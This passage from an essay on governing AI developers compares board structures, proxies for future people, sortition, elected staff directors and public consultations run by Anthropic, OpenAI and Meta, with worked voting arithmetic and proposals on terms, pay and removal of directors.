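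The history of the Hungarian commissioner suggests that an office needs protection from the people who created it. If a developer appoints a director or trustee to speak for future people, somebody outside the company should be able to object when it tries to abolish the post. OpenAI already has to warn California's attorney general before the OpenAI Foundation weakens its own rights over the company's board. A long term also helps the holder take unpopular positions. The Welsh commissioner serves for seven years, whereas Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time.

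The comparison with nuclear waste is weakest on the nature of the harm. Engineers know what is inside a reactor and how quickly it decays. They badly misjudged the cost of dealing with it, but the work was familiar. Nobody can draw up a similar list of what an AI developer's models might do over the next century, so trustees wouldn't know which costs they were saving for, a more serious problem than choosing a discount rate.

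Decisions about nuclear waste can also be made slowly. Canada chose a site 22 years after passing its law, and the used fuel stayed in storage while people argued. An AI developer can train and release a new model in less than a year. Howe could wait for a public inquiry to finish, but an official with her powers at an AI developer might still be writing recommendations about one model when the company replaced it with the next.

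When the cost of decommissioning rose, the British government provided more than £10 billion in two years. No government has given a comparable guarantee for harm caused by AI. Even with one, money would be a poor remedy if a model helped somebody start a pandemic.

A proxy for future people would also have a harder job at an AI developer. It's safe to assume that people in 2125 won't want radioactive waste in their drinking water. But they might be grateful for a powerful model that led to new medicines, or they might wish that nobody had built it, and the proxy wouldn't know which. She could still argue with some confidence against irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because waiting would let later people decide for themselves.

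## Choosing the mix and filling the seats

A board that works well in one institution may depend on help that another doesn't have. A pension fund with a weak trustee still has a list of its members, an actuary who can estimate what it owes them, and usually an employer who can pay more. The table compares eight institutions on five questions that affect how much each depends on its board members.

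| Institution | Can anyone name the beneficiaries? | Can anyone measure the duty? | Can anyone repair an error? | Who can enforce the duty? | Who fills the seats? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing | Yes, the shareholders | Partly, by financial results | Lost money often, lost lives never | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Workplace pension fund | Yes, the members | Yes, in money | Usually, with higher contributions | Members and regulators | Employers, governments, members or unions |
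| Large German company | Yes, shareholders and workers | Partly | Usually | Mainly the company and its shareholders | Shareholders and workers, half each |
| Danish enterprise foundation | Often not, since it serves a purpose | Partly, by the company's survival and profits | Often | The Business Authority, within narrow limits | Usually the sitting directors |
| Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund | Only some, since many aren't born yet | Yes, though past cost estimates were far too low | A shortfall, yes, with public money | Mainly the government | The energy secretary and EDF |
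| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | No | Hardly | Sometimes | Auditors can criticise, but campaigners couldn't sue | Welsh ministers |
| OpenAI Foundation | No, its mission covers all of humanity | Hardly | Not always | Two attorneys general | The sitting directors |
| Anthropic's trust | No | Hardly | Not always | The company and groups of long-standing stockholders | The sitting trustees, after consulting the company |

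Directors of an AI developer have much less help of this kind than pension trustees. Nobody is likely to produce a list of everyone AI affects, or a good measure of safety, any time soon. Companies and legislatures could much more quickly change who enforces the duty and who fills the seats. Stronger enforcement would help, but a court will struggle to tell a bad decision from an unlucky one when the duty is this vague. A lot therefore still depends on how directors get their seats.

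### Who elects, if AI affects everyone?

One democratic option is to let the people an AI developer affects elect some of its directors. Users are the easiest to reach, but a celebrity or a government with enough fake accounts could win their vote. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. India's electorate is close to that size, but India checks that each voter is a real person with one vote, while OpenAI mostly knows its users only as accounts. If 1% of those users voted and ten candidates stood, someone could win with just over 900,000 votes.

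Users are also only some of the people with something at stake, since someone who has lost her job to AI may never have opened a chatbot. The board's decisions partly determine whom the company affects. A model affects few outsiders while it stays in the laboratory, but it may affect people on every continent if anybody can download it. So nobody could know who should vote for a board until that board had made its decisions.

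*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, sets out the weaker principle that people affected by a policy should have the right to communicate about its contents and to understand the reasons for it. A company could meet that standard with good consultation and honest explanations, without giving anyone a board seat, but it would then be free to ignore people's comments.

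### The cost of disagreement

Even if a developer could identify every group with a stake, there is a case against putting them all on the board. Hansmann (2006) argues in *Ownership and Organizational Form* that joint decisions are costly when groups have different interests. His argument is about ownership, which he defines as the right to control a company and receive its net earnings. Companies nearly always belong to one group of their "patrons", the people who buy from them or supply them with labour, goods or money.

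Owning a company protects a group from it. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American farmers couldn't judge the contents of the fertiliser that investor-owned producers sold them, and the producers took advantage. Farmers responded by setting up cooperatives to make and sell it. But ownership has its own costs, such as supervising managers and reaching agreement. Hansmann therefore looks for the group *j* with the lowest total of

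C(*j* owns) + Σᵢ C(contracts with group *i* when *j* owns),

where the sum covers all the company's groups of patrons.

In an example with invented numbers, contracts with all of an AI developer's patrons might cost $1 billion a year if users owned the company, because it would have no reason to exploit them. Ownership might cost another $4 billion because users would disagree with each other and supervise the company weakly, which brings the total to $5 billion. If investors owned the company, contracts might cost $3 billion and ownership only $500 million, for a total of $3.5 billion. Investors would then be the more efficient owners, although users are the ones who need protection.

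Disagreement slows a board down and can lead to bad decisions. Suppose nine directors each represent a different group, and a plan would earn five groups $1 million each and cost the other four $10 million each. It passes 5–4 and leaves the groups $35 million worse off in total. Decisions can also favour whichever group is best informed or controls the agenda.

Hansmann bases his argument on the kinds of companies that exist. Partnerships of two or three people often combine unlike interests, such as one partner with money and another who manages the business, but larger companies almost never do. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though several crops would spread their risk, and some leading law firms used to divide profits strictly by age to avoid arguments. Interests can differ even within one group. *The Ownership of Enterprise*, a review of Hansmann's book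 of the same name, gives the example of older workers who prefer less risk than younger ones.

This is good evidence that disagreement is costly, but how costly is less clear. Hansmann admits he can't tell whether the main cost comes from the arguing or the resulting decisions. A director with one vote in nine also has much less power than an owner. In Germany, giving workers a third of the seats didn't reduce investment, and the less favourable results come from companies where workers have half.

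A more serious problem for AI is that Hansmann's sum covers only people who deal with the company. A pensioner who loses his savings to a fraudster's chatbot has bought nothing from the developer and sold nothing to it. The sum leaves out his loss, so an arrangement can count as efficient even when it is terrible for him.

Hansmann's solution for people who need protection but are too scattered to act as owners is a nonprofit. Donors to Oxfam can't check what their contributions paid for, and organising them as owners would cost too much, so the charity has no owners who could profit by cheating them. People affected by AI are even more scattered, which is a decent argument for bodies like the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust. The argument is weaker than it is for Oxfam, because both bodies oversee companies whose shareholders expect a profit.

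Theorists of stakeholder governance start by asking who has something at stake. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a standard definition of a stakeholder from the management scholar Edward Freeman: anyone who affects a company's objectives or is affected by them. This would include the defrauded pensioner. The definition may be too broad, since the same article uses it to suggest that AI agents could become stakeholders in the companies that rely on them. It helps directors notice whom they might harm, but they can't use it to decide who should have a vote.

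Landemore replies on democratic grounds that a small number of people are making decisions about AI for everyone else, and that more people need a say before anyone makes those decisions. She also points to an experiment in which public input made a model less biased in some areas. If she is right, disagreement has benefits to weigh against the drawbacks Hansmann describes, because people with different lives notice different problems.

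Each argument seems right about a different stage of a decision. Diverse groups help while a company is working out what could go wrong, but hinder it when it has to decide quickly. This favours consulting widely and keeping the board fairly small. But consultation works only if the people running it want to hear the answers, and giving representatives a few seats is a way to make sure that someone on the board does.

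### Five ways to fill a seat

**Appointment by a public body** gives a director some democratic backing, because voters can remove the government that chose her. A committee can screen candidates for competence, as in Canada's pension system. Politicians are already discussing public ownership of AI companies, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake. Sam Altman told Sanders he couldn't support a stake that large but liked the general idea, and President Trump spoke of a partnership with the American public.

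A government with a large stake in a developer might reasonably ask for board seats, but it would profit from the growth it was supposed to keep safe, and it would have no mandate from people in other countries. Americans may not want their government to choose directors either. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry on safeguards for AI. The government could still set up the appointment process and leave the shortlist to experts, but the next administration could drop the arrangement unless it was written into law.

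**Nomination by organisations** is good at finding competent people. A scientific academy, a consumer association and a union federation would each know candidates that a founder had never met. The arrangement can also last a long time, since such organisations outlast their leaders. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the nominating organisations decides which interests count, and a list written in 2026 would leave out groups that form in 2040. An organisation's officials may also stop representing its members' views, so the nomination right should probably be reviewed every ten years or so.

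**Election** has the strongest claim to legitimacy when the voters are easy to list and understand what they are voting about. A developer's staff meet these conditions fairly well, but its users don't. Elections don't guarantee competence, which is why pension funds with appointed board members did better than those with elected ones. But an elected seat has defenders, because thousands of employees would know what they were losing if a company tried to abolish the staff's director.

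**Random selection**, or sortition, fills seats by lot, much like jury service. In Denizen's *Citizens Assemblies*, Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the organisation DemNext, argues that lobbyists have less influence over people chosen this way because they have no campaign to pay for and no re-election to seek. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made the case for using sortition to govern AI.

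Random selection doesn't work well for one or two board seats. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, two directors drawn by lot will include nobody from it 81% of the time, whereas a panel of 100 drawn the same way will almost never leave it out. A randomly chosen director would also face experienced executives alone. Letting a randomly drawn panel of 100 choose the director makes more sense. An expert committee could find six competent candidates, and the panel could interview them over a few weekends.

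Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes something similar for the written principles that guide AI models. A hundred randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three sets of principles from submissions by companies, researchers and the public. A developer could ignore all three, but it would lose access to federal contracts that require one of them. Choosing from a vetted list is realistic for non-specialists, and few developers would give up the contracts.

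The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that researchers pay too much attention to temporary panels and too little to lasting democratic publics. This matters for boards because a panel that disbands after choosing a director leaves nobody to notice if she stops asking difficult questions. A standing panel that replaced a third of its members each year would be better, though lobbyists would have time to get to know the members.

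**A proxy** speaks for those who can't choose a representative, such as people not yet born. British company law already requires directors to consider a similar interest, the environment, which has no legal status of its own and can't complain if they ignore it. A proxy can be an expert, but she has a weak claim to legitimacy and, like Hungary's commissioner, would be easy to demote. Her job will be easiest to defend if it is narrow, for example to object to irreversible steps and get a written answer.

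### What happened when developers asked the public

Several AI developers have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The two organizations sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on proposed rules or added their own on the online platform Polis. The researchers turned the results into a set of written principles, called a "constitution", and trained a model on it.

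The Collective Intelligence Project reports in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that the new model was less biased on a range of stereotypes. But Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the exercise as an experiment, and the exercise doesn't seem to have changed who writes the rules. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a small internal team had written it with help from some outside experts and the model itself, according to Landemore. In 2025 the company had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, but the interviews didn't give users a vote.

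In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, as *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between five and twenty sensitive prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

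The 80% figure offers limited reassurance because participants judged answers that OpenAI had selected and never reviewed the Model Spec itself. The model that ranked the answers had also been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this and the small sample, and says it didn't show participants its final proposals. Its internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

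Meta has gone furthest in letting participants talk to each other. For its Community Forums, polling firms recruit a representative sample in each country, and participants read briefing material, discuss it in groups of eight to ten and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after. Meta lists forums on generative AI with 1,545 people in 2023 and 887 in 2024. It says an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality contributed directly to one new feature that detects speech and mutes it automatically. In most cases, though, the results "inform" its decisions.

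Meta also joined companies including Microsoft, Oracle and Cohere in a forum on AI agents (Siu, 2025, *Let the Public Govern AI*). The forum took place in India and the United States in November 2025, with 503 participants. An official at Meta told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to democratic input "is very real". That may be true, but the claim would be more credible if Meta had promised in advance to use the results.

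None of these exercises bound the companies, which also chose the questions. The exercises covered how chatbots and agents should behave, but not whether to release a dangerous model or who should sit on the board. They were closer to good market research than to representation, though market research can still be valuable. If OpenAI's participants had strongly disliked the way its models discuss suicide, for instance, the company would surely have wanted to know.

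Governments don't necessarily bind themselves to follow citizens' recommendations either. After three months of discussions that included AI, about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy. The Commission said these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a firmer procedure in Ireland, where a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. An AI developer could easily do something similar by promising that its board would answer every recommendation in public within 90 days and give reasons for each refusal.

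*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding which values and risks a society accepts, setting limits on emergency action in advance, and judging afterwards whether an institution behaved legitimately. It says they are bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy. This seems right. An assembly could decide in March how much help with cyberattacks a model may give, and leave a safety committee to apply that limit when a model fails a test in June.

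Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly for a different reason. They compare AI developers to hunters who would each rather help catch a stag, but will chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. Developers might likewise slow down together if each could trust the rest. Evaluators whom a company engages, and who judge it by its own standards, can't give its rivals that confidence. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness independent of both companies and governments. An assembly could be that independent, but it would still need technical evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the companies.

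### Nine directors and one briefing

As an illustration, suppose nine directors vote on questions that have a right answer. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least five of them are right is

Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* directors out of nine. So the majority is right about 90% of the time, much more often than any one director.

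Now suppose that half the time all nine directors follow the same management briefing, which is also right 70% of the time. In those cases the board does no better than a single director, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 80%.

In this example, losing some expertise does less damage than relying on one source. If three of the nine directors were right only 60% of the time but all nine still made up their own minds, the majority would be right about 86% of the time. A staff representative who knows less about finance could therefore improve the board, provided she brings information the others don't have.

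Three representatives can't outvote six directors who follow a mistaken briefing. If only three board members follow the mistaken briefing and the other six check for themselves, the majority is right about 82% of the time. Most of the board needs other sources of information, so it would be a mistake to leave the checking to the representatives.

Real directors won't behave as neatly as the arithmetic assumes, and many board decisions have no right answer that everyone would accept. Directors can't use the arithmetic to decide how much danger to the public is worth a given benefit, and questions like that are the stronger reason to have people from different groups on the board.

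### Twenty-three appointments

If a board has seven seats and directors stay for six years on average, it will fill about 23 seats in twenty years (7 × 20 ÷ 6). Even excellent founding directors would serve for only about six of those years on average, and whoever controls appointments will control the board long after those directors have left.

Turnover can be much faster than this. By January 2026, less than three years after Anthropic's trust was made public, four of its five founding members had left, the last two when their terms ended that month, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. A company that wants to reassure people about the next few decades should therefore say less about its directors' careers and more about who will pick their successors.

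Small biases in an appointment rule also add up over 23 appointments. A chief executive who can quietly discourage one awkward candidate in five will have kept four or five of them off the board, though no single case would look odd. Boards that choose their own members can drift in the same way without anyone intending it. Splitting the appointments between several bodies reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to all drift in the same direction.

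### Three boards and three decisions

Comparing three versions of a twelve-seat board makes some of the difficulties easier to see, though what each would do is a guess. The first has twelve independent directors. The second has eight, plus two elected by staff and two chosen by a public panel. The third has six, plus three elected by staff and three chosen by the panel. On each board, a motion needs seven votes to pass.

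Suppose a safety team warns that a new model helps beginners carry out cyberattacks, but managers want to launch it anyway. The all-independent board can stop the launch if it hears the warning and takes it seriously. If the second board's four representatives favour stopping, it needs three of its eight independent directors to agree. If the equal board's six representatives favour stopping, it needs only one independent director to agree.

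That assumes the representatives vote together, and they may not. Staff directors with valuable shares might prefer to launch. On the equal board, the three panel directors would then need four of the six independents for a majority against it. A 6–6 tie is also quite possible, and the release would then go ahead unless the company's rule requires the board's approval. For a dangerous model, requiring approval could matter as much as adding two representatives, and would be far easier.

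If an AI company wants to sell $20 billion of new shares to pay for data centres, independent directors with experience in finance are probably best at judging the price. Representatives are more likely to ask what else the buyer gets, such as early access to models. On a board with four representatives, they can raise this question but can't delay the sale.

Hansmann's worry looks most serious for the equal board. The staff directors could refuse to support the sale without a promise about lay-offs, and the panel's directors might want money for schools. Each demand could be reasonable, but if the bargaining took a month and the share price fell by 5%, the company would raise $1 billion less. The independent majority should probably still decide most share sales, but a sale that changes who controls the company could also require the representatives' consent.

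**Setting money aside for later harm.** Suppose the company has annual revenue of $50 billion and could pay 1% of it, or $500 million a year, to separate trustees, who would hold it for people its models harm in later decades. None of the three boards is well suited to this. Independent directors gain nothing from it and have to explain the cost to shareholders. Staff would rather spend the money on salaries or research. Directors chosen by a public panel might reasonably want to spend it on people who need help now.

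The equal board could even be the worst, because its two sides can most easily reach a deal at the expense of people who aren't there. A pay rise for staff and a dividend for shareholders would satisfy almost everyone in the room. It would be safer to write the 1% into the company's charter and require the votes of nine of the twelve directors to suspend a payment. A proxy for future people would be more useful here than in the other two decisions, since she could at least make her fellow directors explain why they wanted to stop saving.

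### Terms, pay, staff and removal

Putting representatives on a board achieves little if the board decides nothing. Stelling and colleagues found in December 2025 that nine of twelve developers scored 10% or less on board-level oversight of risk in their safety frameworks. In most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to release a model. A developer should therefore settle which decisions must go to the board before debating who should sit on it.

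Terms of about six years, with a few ending every other year, would give directors time to learn the technology and prevent anyone from replacing the whole board at once. It is harder to decide whether representatives should be able to stand again, because the prospect of re-election gives them a reason to keep listening to the people who chose them, but also a reason to favour what those people want this year. Allowing staff directors one renewal seems a fair compromise, but a single long term is better for a proxy, whose constituents can't vote anyway.

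Representatives should receive the same pay as other directors, in cash, and it should be enough for an ordinary employee or a nurse to accept the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't directly pay the people who supervise it. They suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays her pension, and they want developers to contribute to a common fund run by an independent body. Their proposal is for outside supervisors, but the same fund could pay representative directors and their advisers.

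Part-time directors also need staff. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that astronauts' lives depend on. Even two analysts who answered to the representatives could read a 200-page test report and point out the three pages that matter. Representatives should get the same papers as everyone else on the board, at the same time, and be able to call the head of safety without asking the chief executive.

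Confidentiality is more awkward. Suppose a staff director learns that the company has found a serious weakness in a model. Her colleagues elected her to look out for this sort of thing, but if she tells them, the news may reach hackers or, at a listed company, people who trade on it. Requiring total silence would cut her off from the people she represents, but if she could share anything, the other directors would have good reason to talk without her.

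One option is to let a staff director disclose that a disagreement took place, but not its details. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company may keep the content of a decision record secret, but never its existence. A staff director could then tell her colleagues that she had objected to two releases that year and that the board had answered both objections in writing. She could also consult a few employees who had agreed to the same secrecy, and if the board ignored a warning of serious danger, she could take it to a regulator.

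Only the group that chose a representative, or a court that finds good cause, should be able to remove her. The group should also have to agree before the company abolishes the seat. A company that can't dismiss a director can still be very slow to replace one, so if a seat is still empty after 90 days, an outside body could appoint someone from the last shortlist to serve until the group makes its choice.
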